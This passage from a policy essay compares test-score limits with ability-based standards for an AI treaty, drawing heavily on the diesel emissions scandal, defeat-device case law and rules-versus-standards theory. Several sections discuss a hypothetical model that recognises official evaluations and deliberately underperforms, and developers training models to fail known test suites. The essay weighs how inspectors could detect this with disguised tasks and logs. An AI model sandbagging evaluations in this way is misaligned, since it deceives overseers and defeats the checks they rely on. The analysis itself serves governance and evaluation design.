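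Better supervision might have prevented some of this. The ICCT's *Official vs. real-world road-load parameters in EU vehicle efficiency testing* (2016) compared official and independent track results for 19 models. The official resistance was too low for every model, which made the CO2 figures 7.2% too low on average. For models also sold in the United States, the official American values gave an error of only 1.8%. American regulators publish these values, retest cars and have fined manufacturers for unrealistic ones. When the ICCT asked six European authorities for their values, four refused or did not reply.

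Repeating the European test would have revealed little, because other laboratories could reproduce an official figure that was a poor guide to real driving. The ICCT (2013) examined tests that closely resembled type approval, on cars that the manufacturers had supplied. The results were much closer to the official figures, and the difference did not grow markedly over time.

A few manufacturers also used software that recognised the test. A large gap between test and road results can't prove that a manufacturer did this. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by the campaign group T&E, acknowledged this limitation when it discussed Mercedes, BMW and Peugeot models with gaps of around 50%. An investigator has to show that the car behaved differently because it was being tested.

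### Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. They published their results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both had met it in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly met the limit on the road as well, so the route was not unreasonably demanding.

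Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling nearly 500,000 cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the update and found it made little difference. American regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results, and in early September 2015 the company admitted it had used software to cheat the emissions test. On 18 September the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation that covered about 482,000 cars and put their NOx emissions at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen soon said about 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

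The software detected tests from signals such as speed, air pressure, engine running time and steering wheel position. During a test the car is on rollers, so its wheels turn but nobody steers. When the signals matched a test, the emission controls worked fully, and at other times the car switched to a mode that polluted far more.

The researchers found the discrepancy by measuring cars outside the official test, which they could do without anyone's permission. Volkswagen took another 16 months to explain it, and did so only after regulators had put its next models at risk. An AI inspectorate could find a similar discrepancy in M's behaviour and still need a way to make the developer explain it.

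### One definition and two courts

Volkswagen's software was a defeat device under American law and under Regulation 715/2007, the EU law behind the Euro 5 and Euro 6 standards. The EU definition covers any part of a car's design that senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" in order to change how the emission controls work, if the change makes them less effective in conditions reasonably expected in normal use. The law allows exceptions, including one for devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to operate the car safely.

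Many manufacturers used a less obvious method called a thermal window. Their emission controls worked fully within a range of air temperatures and less well outside it. The manufacturers argued that reducing the controls outside that range kept deposits from clogging the engine. The test always took place at temperatures inside the window, so the controls worked fully during it without the car having to recognise a test.

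In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the argument about deposits, ruling that the exception covers only sudden and immediate damage, not ordinary clogging and ageing. In July 2022 it considered Volkswagen cars whose emissions controls worked fully only between 15°C and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. It held that this was a defeat device, because Europeans often drive in colder weather. It added that no manufacturer could justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year in normal conditions, since the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

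An English judge has since read the same definition much more narrowly. About 1.6 million owners sued manufacturers over diesel cars built mostly between 2012 and 2018. In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), the High Court examined roughly 40 alleged devices in sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. The owners claimed that only about seven of these recognised the test, and that none was the same as Volkswagen's.

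The claimants wanted emission controls to work almost exactly as they did in the test, even at −15°C or 40°C. In their view, a tiny, brief reduction in the controls' effectiveness at −10°C would make a car illegal. Cockerill thought this would make all or nearly all Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars illegal, while some manufacturers' arguments came close to allowing anything "so long as the test is passed".

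On 10 July 2026 she ruled that a defeat device has to sense the test, or its boundaries, and that the manufacturer must have intended it to make the controls perform better in the test than on the road. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road wasn't enough. Brick Court Chambers (2026), a group of barristers, counts one unlawful device out of ten alleged against Mercedes and one out of six against Peugeot-Citroën. Those alleged against Ford, Renault and Nissan were all lawful.

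*Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Constable, 2026), a later ruling in the same litigation, describes how the two unlawful devices worked. The Mercedes device controlled the engine's coolant temperature, and its timer let it run for slightly longer than the test. Mercedes's expert had no credible explanation for this. The Peugeot-Citroën device split each main injection of fuel in two, in conditions matching the motorway part of the test. In road tests it operated for only one second. Cockerill accepted that the device's main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still held that it recognised the test, because it gave its best results in the test.

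Cockerill also recorded what she would have found from the same evidence about the cars under a broader definition. According to Constable, 12 of the devices alleged against Mercedes, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan would then have been unlawful, and the claimants calculated that 12 of the 20 sample cars would have had at least one. Under her own definition the number was three, according to Leigh Day (2026), one of the claimants' law firms.

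The claimants' lawyers say that she declined to follow several post-Brexit rulings of the EU court, so devices that are probably illegal in the EU are legal in Britain (Legal Futures, *Appeal in offing after Dieselgate ruling goes largely for car makers*). In October she refused permission to appeal, but the claimants can still ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Constable let the trial on compensation go ahead against Mercedes alone, which has told the court that its customers suffered no loss (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*).

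An AI treaty that left each country's courts to interpret a similar clause could produce the same split. The United States might find M lawful while China found it forbidden under the same clause, each with a respectable legal argument. One international body would have to give the final interpretation.

### Limits that apply on the road

A regulator can avoid some of these arguments by limiting emissions measured on the road. The United States began doing this for trucks after a 1998 settlement with seven engine manufacturers. The companies had allegedly programmed truck engines to save fuel at steady highway speeds, which greatly increased NOx emissions, yet the engines had all passed the laboratory test. The companies paid about $83 million in penalties and accepted "not-to-exceed" limits that apply on the road.

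These limits covered a zone of engine speeds and loads instead of a fixed trip. Within the zone, emissions averaged over at least 30 seconds could not exceed 1.25 times the laboratory limit. A manufacturer could no longer prepare for a known sequence of speeds, but it still knew the boundaries of the zone. The EPA later found that less than a tenth of typical driving data counted towards the limit, largely because the rules excluded conditions such as low loads and cool exhaust. It has adopted a different method for engines from 2027.

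The EU made road tests part of type approval for new car models in September 2017. A driver takes the car on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes, with roughly equal distances in town, on country roads and on motorways, while portable equipment measures its NOx emissions. The exact trip can't be known in advance. Diesels approved under these rules have since emitted much less NOx in roadside measurements.

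But the rules still define which weather and hills count. The table compares the old laboratory test with the EU's road test and with what Cockerill regarded as normal driving.

| Conditions | Temperature | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Old laboratory test | 20–30°C | Not applicable |
| Normal driving, according to Cockerill | 3–30°C | Up to 600 m |
| EU road test, moderate conditions | 0–30°C | Up to 700 m |
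| EU road test, extended conditions | −7–35°C | Up to 1,300 m |

In extended conditions, testers divide the measured emissions by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit. A trip at −10°C doesn't count, although people in Finland drive at that temperature every winter.

The EU also allowed cars to emit more on the road than in the laboratory by multiplying the limit by a "conformity factor". The factor was meant to account for errors in the portable equipment and to give manufacturers time to adapt. The first factor was 2.1, which raised the Euro 6 limit from 80 to 168 mg per kilometre. The next was 1.5, for a limit of 120 mg, and the EU later cut it to 1.43 and then to 1.1.

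Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had weakened a limit that only the EU's legislators could change. A lower EU court agreed in December 2018. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned that decision, ruling that the cities could not sue because the rule did not directly concern them. It did not decide whether the Commission had the power to set the factors.

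The completed Article A makes no allowance for error, but a later negotiator might propose one in the same way. A factor of 1.1 would raise the limit on Suite S from 50% to 55%, so M could solve 109 of the 200 tasks and still be legal. A factor of 2.1 would remove the limit, since no model can score 105%. If the inspectorate could set the factor in a technical annex, it could change what the treaty forbids without an amendment.

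### A new laboratory test and fuel meters

In 2017 the EU also began replacing the old laboratory cycle with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h. The new procedure has stricter rules for measuring a car's resistance on the track.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses German drivers' records to compare real emissions with the official figures from both tests. For cars registered in 2018, real emissions were 30% above the figure from the old test, but only about 8% above the figure from the new one. The new test made the official figures more accurate without making the cars cleaner. In the same records, the gap then grew again, reaching 12% by 2023.

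Since 2021 the EU has required new cars with combustion engines to record all the fuel they burn and the distance they travel. Garages read the data during repairs, and some cars send it wirelessly. The purpose, according to the European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026), is to keep laboratory figures representative of emissions on the road. Díaz and colleagues used readings from nearly eight million cars. The table shows how much, on average, real CO2 emissions exceeded the official figures.

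| Year of registration | Combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The combustion figures are higher than those from German drivers, probably because the drivers' records come mostly from private cars, and company cars have larger gaps. The data include about 42% of the cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023, which had made fewer visits to a garage.

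A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains, or on petrol or diesel, so its official emissions figure depends on an assumption about how often owners charge it. For cars registered in 2021–2023, regulators assumed owners would drive electrically 84% of the time, but the recorded share was 27%, according to T&E (2025). For 2024, T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports average emissions of 145 g per kilometre, compared with an official 24 g. The EU plans to correct the assumption further in 2027, and T&E says car manufacturers are lobbying against the change.

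In 2015 the ICCT predicted a gap of 23% under the new test in 2020, rising to 31% in 2025. That now looks too pessimistic for combustion cars, but plug-in hybrids raised the average gap for cars registered in 2021–2023 from 18% to 47%. Regulators had fixed many of the old test's faults but kept an assumption that mattered little until more people owned plug-in hybrids.

Because of the gaps, the EU's CO2 targets have achieved less than they appear to. The official average for new cars fell by 28% from 2018 to 2023, while real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding cars with no exhaust emissions, the real reduction was 1%.

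EU law requires the Commission to consider adjusting each manufacturer's results from 2030, using the recorded data. Díaz and colleagues would tighten a manufacturer's target if its gap grew. If a company's gap widened from 18% to 24%, for example, its target of 100 g per kilometre might fall to about 95 g (100 × 1.18/1.24), which would cancel the benefit of doing better only in the test. The calculation has to be done separately for each company, because average gaps for combustion cars range from 9% at Toyota to 26% at Renault and Fiat.

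### A test that M can recognise

Suppose M has learned to detect Suite S and performs worse when it does. It scores 46% in the official test but would have scored 58% if it had classified the tasks as a customer's work. The completed Article A would allow M. A ban on circumvention, modelled on the EU's rule about defeat devices, could forbid it, but the expert body would then have to find out what M can do when it doesn't detect a test. This is close to what Article B requires, and the official score alone would no longer determine whether M is allowed.

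The question is still easier in one respect, because the expert body would only have to compare M with itself. It could disguise some of the 200 tasks as ordinary requests and see whether M did better on them. M's home state would reply that the disguised tasks were easier, or that M had used different tools. Car engineers have had the same problem under better conditions. According to the High Court's summary, none of the methods for isolating one software setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory, even though the experts could put a car on rollers and load its original software.

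Requiring proof of intent would cause more trouble. Engineers at Volkswagen wrote the code that recognised the test, and investigators could examine it. Evaluation awareness, however, can arise in training without anyone at the company planning it. If the treaty followed Cockerill's definition, M's home state could admit that M did worse in tests and still win the dispute because nobody had intended it. A careless developer would be legally safer than a dishonest one, though their models might be equally dangerous. Developers would also have a reason not to investigate whether their models behave differently in tests.

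Cockerill found intent partly by looking at how each device worked, and an expert body could try to do the same. But a model's weights are hard to interpret, unlike a timer set slightly longer than the official test, so the body would probably need the developer's training records and staff messages.

The EU court's approach, which depends mainly on a device's effect, seems better suited to deciding whether a model is legal. M is equally dangerous whether its habit of hiding its ability is accidental or deliberate. The approach is also harsher, since it could ban a model for a fault that its developer didn't know about and couldn't have found. That would be easier to accept if the developer could retrain and resubmit the model, and if sanctions against the developer's government required proof of intent.

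Testing M on ordinary work would be the closest equivalent to a road test, but the treaty would have to specify which work counts. If the inspectorate looked only at projects costing less than $10,000, a developer could train M to do badly on cheap projects and well on expensive ones. The engine manufacturers faced the same temptation at the edges of the not-to-exceed zone. Random checks outside the usual range would help, as long as the treaty let the expert body act on the results.

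Inspectors could also read the logs of M's work for customers, much as garages read a car's fuel meter, but the logs would be less informative. A car burns fuel on every trip, so the meter's total shows how much it has polluted. M's logs would show research ability only if some customer had asked for research and paid for enough computation, so a year of routine questions would reveal very little about that ability.

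## The arguments for fixed tests and for open standards

European emissions law combines a fixed limit, 80 mg of NOx per kilometre, with a ban on defeat devices whose meaning the courts still dispute. Legal theorists call a provision like the numerical limit a rule, because its authors decide what it forbids before anyone acts. The ban is closer to a standard, because judges decide much of what it forbids later, when they apply it to a case. (This sense of "standard" has nothing to do with technical standards such as Euro 6.)

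In *Rules and Standards in International Law*, Bodansky (2003) uses speed limits as an example: a rule limits drivers to 55 miles per hour, while a standard requires them to travel at a safe speed. Bodansky (2004), in *Rules vs. Standards in International Environmental Law*, treats the two forms as ends of a scale. Rules become more like standards as lawmakers add exceptions that need judgement, and standards become more like rules as decisions accumulate. Article A is near one end of the scale and Article B is near the other, with the completed Article B somewhere in between.

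Most AI limits today are open standards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes current threshold definitions as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy only 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers, and recommended that thresholds match the tests companies run. Governments have less experience limiting capabilities than limiting uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 90 prohibitions on uses of AI but only 24 on capabilities. About a fifth of those 24 are binding, and two fifths name a way to detect a breach.

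### Kaplow's comparison of costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares what the two forms cost. A rule usually costs more to write, because its authors have to decide in advance which facts matter. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to work out what it requires before they act and a court has to do so again afterwards. A rule is therefore cheaper overall once there are enough cases:

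number of cases > (extra cost of writing the rule) / (saving per case)

Tax and traffic laws easily pass this test, since they apply to millions of similar cases. A treaty on frontier AI might produce only a few cases a year.

Suppose the states spend $60 million writing Article A, including the 200 tasks and the annexes, and $10 million writing Article B. An official test under Article A costs $1 million per model, while an investigation under Article B costs $6 million. Article A costs $50 million more to write but saves $5 million per model, so the states recover the extra cost after ten models.

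Now suppose developers learn to beat the suite, and the states have to rewrite it every year at $20 million each time. Four rewrites over five years would add $80 million, and Article A would then need 26 models to break even (130 / 5). The table gives the total cost over five years, in millions of dollars.

| Models examined | Article A, same suite throughout | Article A, suite rewritten yearly | Article B |
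|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 144 | 34 |
| 20 | 80 | 160 | 130 |
| 40 | 100 | 180 | 250 |

With four models, Article B is cheaper even if the suite never changes. With 20, the choice depends on the rewriting.

These totals leave out the costs to developers that read the treaty and comply with it, which Kaplow also counts. If 40 developers a year check whether their planned models will be legal, and each spends $500,000 less on this under Article A, they save $20 million, enough to pay for the year's rewriting. Kaplow also expects people to follow a rule more closely than a standard if it costs them less to find out what the rule requires, and for a dangerous technology this closer compliance matters more than the money saved.

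Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. Rules can be subtle, although critics often compare a crude rule with a subtle standard. The completed Article A already has annexes on tools and scoring, and the states could add tests of planning or original research. Each addition would make the test a better guide to the ability but more expensive to write. The states can probably afford this, because all the amounts in the example are small compared with the harm that a wrong decision about a dangerous model could cause.

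### The case for a fixed test

The argument for Article A has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States must know in advance what they may do.
2. States consent only to obligations that they can foresee.
3. Rivals will abuse any discretion that the treaty gives them.
4. A score on a named test is easier to foresee than a judgement about an ability, and leaves less to anyone's discretion. The treaty should therefore use a test.

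Advance notice matters most when one state's restraint depends on another's. In a prisoner's dilemma, two states are both better off if both stop, but each does worst if it stops alone. Bodansky argues that states in this position need to know exactly what each must do, and that arms control agreements use rules for this reason. If the Chinese government expected American officials to read "able" generously for American models, it would have little reason to read the word strictly for its own.

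But nobody can confidently predict a test score either, which is why Scher and colleagues limit computation instead of capability. A developer whose model scores 52% on the day training ends has already broken Article A. The premise still holds in a weaker form, because under Article A the developer can use practice tasks to tell when to stop training, and Article B allows no such check.

Precise rules don't always make compliance easier to judge. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company may spend heavily on checking a long list of technical requirements, yet find a broad principle easy to follow. The maker of a simple customer service chatbot can tell without a lawyer that Article B doesn't apply to it. Only the few developers near the limit would be unsure, but they are also the ones the treaty most needs to influence.

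The premise about consent comes from the fact that a treaty, unlike most domestic laws, mainly binds those who make it. A state can refuse to sign a rule it dislikes, but if it signs a standard that somebody else will interpret, it may face consequences it never expected. Bodansky gives an example from the climate negotiations that followed the Kyoto Protocol. The Clinton administration wanted strong enforcement with independent settlement of disputes, but it proposed automatic consequences that would have left the new compliance committee no discretion.

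States sometimes accept standards that outsiders interpret, as in human rights and trade law. Bodansky finds this puzzling, and suggests that the members of those regimes may be more alike and trust their tribunals more. The United States and China would have much less reason to trust a panel interpreting an AI treaty.

A fixed text can also surprise the states that agreed to it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union built a system that would put missiles on an orbital path and bring them down before they completed a circuit. The treaty didn't cover this, because an object isn't in orbit until it has gone round the Earth at least once. The missiles could have avoided American early warning radar, and the Soviet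 Union accepted a ban on them only in 1979. The United States had known the treaty's wording but not what it would allow the Soviet Union to do. States that sign Article A would be in a similar position, because they would know the 50% figure but not which models will reach it.

Negotiators often find it easier to agree on a standard, because each government can read it in its own way. The UN climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate and doesn't name a concentration of greenhouse gases, such as 450 or 550 parts per million. Bodansky explains that governments couldn't have agreed on a number, and that scientists didn't know enough to choose one. Both problems could apply to the threshold of 50% on Suite S. But vague wording only postpones the disagreement. Under Article B, the two governments would face it after one of them had spent heavily on M, when compromise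 would be harder.

Domestic law gives good support to the remaining premise, about abuse. An American computer crime statute punishes people who use a computer "without authorization". Read literally, it would make criminals of hundreds of millions of Americans who share a password or look at social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules. A federal appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement", and courts eventually narrowed the law.

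An expert body might narrow Article B in the same way, ruling by ruling, but each ruling would come from a dispute between governments. A panel member could also favor a company from their own country without saying anything false, because the evidence about M's ability is mixed enough to support either conclusion. Bias would therefore be hard to prove.

A test still leaves some discretion, because someone has to choose the tasks and decide which models to examine. If the inspectorate tested every Chinese model above a certain size but accepted American companies' word for theirs, the treaty would be unfair even if every score were accurate. Defenders of Article A can answer that this kind of bias is easier to see and prevent, for instance by requiring a test of every model trained with more than a stated amount of computation.

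The arguments so far depend on a panel interpreting the treaty. According to Bodansky, states more often interpret their own obligations, and their preferences then conflict. A government wants a standard for its own conduct, because that leaves it room to argue that it has complied, but it wants a rule for its rival's. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to self-interpretation, because the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. They could also do so under Article A, but everyone would know the test score.

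### The case for describing the ability

Supporters of Article B start from the danger itself:

1. The harm follows from what a model can do, not from its score.
2. Developers will aim at any fixed target.
3. Tests age faster than states can amend treaties.
4. The treaty should therefore forbid the ability and let any evidence count.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* supports the premise about harm with an example from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. "Vehicle" is a proxy, a term that stands in for whatever lawmakers wanted to prevent. If they were worried about diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive because it also bans electric cars. It is underinclusive if they wanted to stop loud music, since people can still carry speakers into the park. Suite S is a proxy for research ability, so Article A can be overinclusive and underinclusive too.

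A proxy is often worth using even though it misclassifies some cases. The same article accepts that a speed limit of 55 works better than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Drivers can follow the limit and police can enforce it consistently. Ability is also a proxy. Schuett and colleagues describe computation as a proxy for capabilities, "which, in turn, are only a proxy for risk". A model that can do research might never be asked to, and most of the prohibitions in the twenty-jurisdiction survey deal with uses rather than abilities.

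A limit on use would come too late for the danger that worries Scher and colleagues. If M could build a more capable successor within months, the states would want to act before anyone told it to. Their last chance to prevent the use is when M has the ability but hasn't yet used it, and a limit defined by ability is one step closer to the harm than one defined by a test score. This is an advantage only if the expert body can identify the ability more accurately than the test measures it.

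The premise that developers will aim at the target is a form of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how others assess them start working towards the measure instead of its purpose. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI makes this worse because a model can adapt to an evaluation through training without anyone planning it, whereas a school can teach to the test only if its teachers understand the test and change their lessons.

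American chip controls show how quickly a company can respond to a published limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them there as the A800 and H800. The department restricted those too in October 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit, she would control it "the very next day", but this correction took a year, although the new rule came into force within a week of its announcement. To make a similar change, a treaty body would need the agreement of several governments, possibly including the one whose company had found the gap.

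Developers can also game an open standard by limiting the available evidence. M's developer could avoid giving M long research projects, so that no incriminating logs exist, or publish only studies of M's failures. This is harder than training M to fail a known test suite, because Article B lets other states bring evidence that the developer doesn't control. But they have to find that evidence first, and a company that expects a dispute will keep its records private.

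The premise about ageing has strong support where the measure depends on a particular technology. In 1992, the US Congress passed a law that added royalties to the price of digital audio recorders. Legislators expected digital tape to become the normal way to copy music at home, and the law's definition of a digital recording left out music stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court acknowledged that a decision for the maker would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but decided for the maker anyway, because the text was clear. The law was obsolete in less than six years. If a developer found a way to make a model good at research without making it good at tasks like those in Suite S, the expert body would also have to follow the text, even though doing so would defeat its purpose.

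In 1991, American export controls on supercomputers covered any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. The government raised this limit six times, to 85,000 million in 2000, more than 400 times the original. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

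This is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. The limit became outdated because foreign companies were selling equally fast computers, so refusing to export American ones achieved little, even though the computers were still just as useful for designing nuclear weapons. A treaty that bound every state with advanced developers would not have that reason to raise its limit as models improved. If research ability is dangerous today, it will still be dangerous when many companies can build a model that has it, unless people find better ways to control such models. Article A would need new tasks when developers learned to beat the old ones, not because the best models had passed 50%.

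Open standards also become outdated, though this is harder to notice. A phrase such as "without human direction" may mean something different once people routinely supervise hundreds of AI agents at a time. The expert body can change its interpretation without an amendment, but states that never agreed to the new interpretation could fairly object. Supporters of Article A would say this is the same problem of consent they have already raised.

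### Open wording first, precise wording later

Schuett and colleagues propose that national regulators of frontier AI begin with broad principles and close supervision, then make most requirements more specific as knowledge improves. They think capability thresholds and rules on evaluation should stay fairly abstract at first, because the risks are poorly understood, testing is "more art than science", and companies know more about their models than any regulator does. Evaluators have learned a good deal about cheating and elicitation since that assessment in 2024, but their tests have also saturated, so it's unclear whether they are much closer to knowing which score to forbid.

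Regulation can also move from specific rules to general principles. Schuett and colleagues describe how American nuclear regulators first gave power stations specific instructions, which were burdensome and hadn't prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. From the 1990s, the regulators relied more on general principles. But they had started with more expertise than the industry, because the US military developed the technology, and AI regulators don't have that advantage.

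The proposal to start with principles also depends on having a capable regulator. Schuett and colleagues assume that officials are better at assessing companies' practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong. One of their own questions is whether the people bound by a law have interests opposed to its purpose. If so, lawmakers should specify what those people must do or supervise them closely. This favours rules in a treaty, because rival governments have such interests and may resist close supervision. A government that misjudges Article B could also face a strike on its data centres, a far heavier penalty than the fine a company might pay for misjudging a vague principle.

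### Which mistakes each form makes

Either article can forbid a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Under Article A, a harmless model might score above 50% by recalling leaked answers, while a dangerous one might stay below it by failing on purpose. Under Article B, the panel might mistake an impressive demonstration for general ability, or clear a dangerous model because the developer withheld the best evidence.

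Bodansky notes that people often argue for standards when the stakes are high, because each mistake does more harm. Military officials use this argument against a ban on bombing chemical factories. The damage from such an attack usually outweighs the military benefit, but a particular factory might be vital to the enemy or unlikely to cause much pollution if bombed. The argument holds only if the person judging the case will do better than the rule. Commanders at least want to win the war, but some members of an AI panel might want a rival's company to lose.

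Suppose that over several years the expert body considers 100 models, 80 of them harmless and 20 dangerous. These figures are invented to illustrate how many mistakes the body would make under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Harmless models forbidden | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Article A, scores track ability closely | 8 | 3 |
| Article A, scores track ability loosely | 16 | 10 |
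| Article B, cautious panel | 20 | 2 |
| Article B, panel that demands near certainty | 2 | 9 |

Forbidding a harmless model costs $1 billion in lost benefits. The cost of clearing a dangerous one is more disputed, so the next table uses both $5 billion and $50 billion. Each cell gives the total cost of the mistakes, assuming a cautious panel.

| | Clearing a dangerous model costs $5 billion | Clearing a dangerous model costs $50 billion |
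|---|---|---|
| Scores track ability closely | A: $23 billion; B: $30 billion | A: $158 billion; B: $120 billion |
| Scores track ability loosely | A: $66 billion; B: $30 billion | A: $516 billion; B: $120 billion |

Article A does better only in the top left cell. With a test that tracks ability closely, it forbids 12 fewer harmless models than the cautious panel but clears one more dangerous one, so it is better as long as clearing a dangerous model is less than 12 times as bad as forbidding a harmless one. With a test that tracks ability loosely, Article B is better unless clearing a dangerous model is less than half as bad as forbidding a harmless one, which no supporter of the treaty would believe.

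The result changes if the panel demands near certainty before it forbids a model. Article B's mistakes then cost $47 billion in the left column and $452 billion in the right. Article A's mistakes cost less than Article B's in both columns if its scores track ability closely, and more if they don't.

The states could also make Article A more cautious by lowering the limit. Suppose that with a limit of 45% and a test that tracks ability closely, Article A would forbid 18 harmless models and permit only one dangerous one. Its cost in the right column would fall from $158 billion to $68 billion, well below the cautious panel's $120 billion. M, which scored 46%, would then be illegal. The panel could become more cautious too, so a fair comparison would set each article at the level of caution that suits the costs of the two errors. That level depends mainly on the ratio between those costs. How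 well the test tracks ability matters more for the choice between the articles.

Nobody knows the real figures. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will put the cost of clearing a dangerous model far above $50 billion. But forbidding a harmless model could cost much more than $1 billion if the accused government refused to comply and other states attacked its data centres. Schuett and colleagues observe that more cautious regulators include more systems. Governments that view the danger differently would therefore disagree about the limit even if they agreed on every fact about the test.

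The tables also treat each mistake as independent, which makes the test look more reliable than it is. Once one developer discovers how to train a dangerous model to score 46%, it can do the same with its next model, and other developers may copy the method. Developers could use a single weakness in Suite S to get most of the 20 dangerous models cleared. A panel's mistakes are less likely to repeat, unless its members favour one country.

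## Combining a test and an ability in one article

A treaty can combine Articles A and B by prohibiting the ability and giving the test score a fixed legal effect. Drafters then have to decide who must prove what after a high score and after a low one.

### What a score can do

A rebuttable presumption treats proof of one fact as proof of another unless contrary evidence overturns it. Suppose a treaty presumes that any model scoring at least 50% on Suite S can do AI research. If model M scored 52%, its home state would have to show that M probably can't, but if it scored 46%, the accuser would have to show that it can.

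A stricter treaty could treat a high score as conclusive but still let the accuser use other evidence against a model with a low score. This fits the evidence about deliberate failure, because a developer can train a strong model to do badly far more easily than a weak model can do well by accident. But M's home state could no longer argue that M scored high by recalling leaked answers.

Drafters who care most about certainty for developers could do the opposite and let a low score protect a model unless the accuser shows circumvention. This works best with a test on which deliberately scoring low would cost the developer money. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's argument that a developer can make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To look weak on a broad capability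 index, Kaplan argues, the developer has to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors may catch the lie. This argument doesn't cover a model that does badly only in official tests, which is why the protection needs the exception for circumvention.

| Form | Score of 50% or more | Score below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | Home state must show that M lacks the ability | Accuser must show that M has it |
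| High score is final | M is forbidden | Accuser must show that M has it |
| Low score protects | Expert body weighs all the evidence | M is allowed unless the accuser shows circumvention |

If a treaty names the ability in its text and lists the tests in an annex, states still have to decide whether a test score is final or only evidence. The result is Article A with a statement of purpose attached if the score is final, and Article B if it is only evidence. The advantage of an annex is that states can usually change it faster than the treaty itself.

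Whether a presumption is fair depends on how closely the test tracks ability. In the invented figures for 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, Article A forbade 17 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones when the test tracked ability closely, so 68% of the models above the limit were dangerous. When the test tracked ability loosely, the article forbade 10 dangerous models and 16 harmless ones, so only 38% were dangerous and a presumption based on that test would be wrong more often than right.

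The right to rebut also has a drawback, because home states control most of the evidence. Suppose that, with the closer test, they use this right to clear six of the eight harmless high scorers but also one of the 17 dangerous ones. The treaty gains from this only if clearing a dangerous model is less than six times as bad as forbidding a harmless one. Now suppose accusers may bring other evidence against low scorers, and that they catch two of the three dangerous models but also persuade the expert body to forbid four harmless ones. The treaty gains from this if clearing a dangerous model is more than twice as bad as forbidding a harmless one. Governments that greatly fear dangerous models should therefore prefer to make high scores final and low scores open to challenge.

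### Describing the tasks without listing them

A treaty can also describe the kinds of task that count and leave the inspectorate to write new tasks for each model. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes this approach. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory, and describes tasks to test each area. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

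The definition deliberately describes tasks instead of specifying a dataset, so there is no fixed list of answers to leak. Anyone can try the tasks by hand and add the best tests available at the time. Evaluators can also write harder examples as models improve, as long as the examples still fit the description.

The drawback is that two evaluators may write tasks of different difficulty and get different totals for the same model. A research group can tolerate this, but M's home state would accuse the inspectorate of choosing hard or easy tasks to get the result it wanted. One remedy borrows from how lawyers select juries and arbitrators. Each state could propose 20 research projects that fit the description and then strike out ten of the other's. The remaining 20 would exclude the projects each side most distrusted.

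This form doesn't change the burden of proof unless the treaty adds a presumption. The expert body gets more recent evidence, but it still has to decide what the evidence shows.

### The EU AI Act

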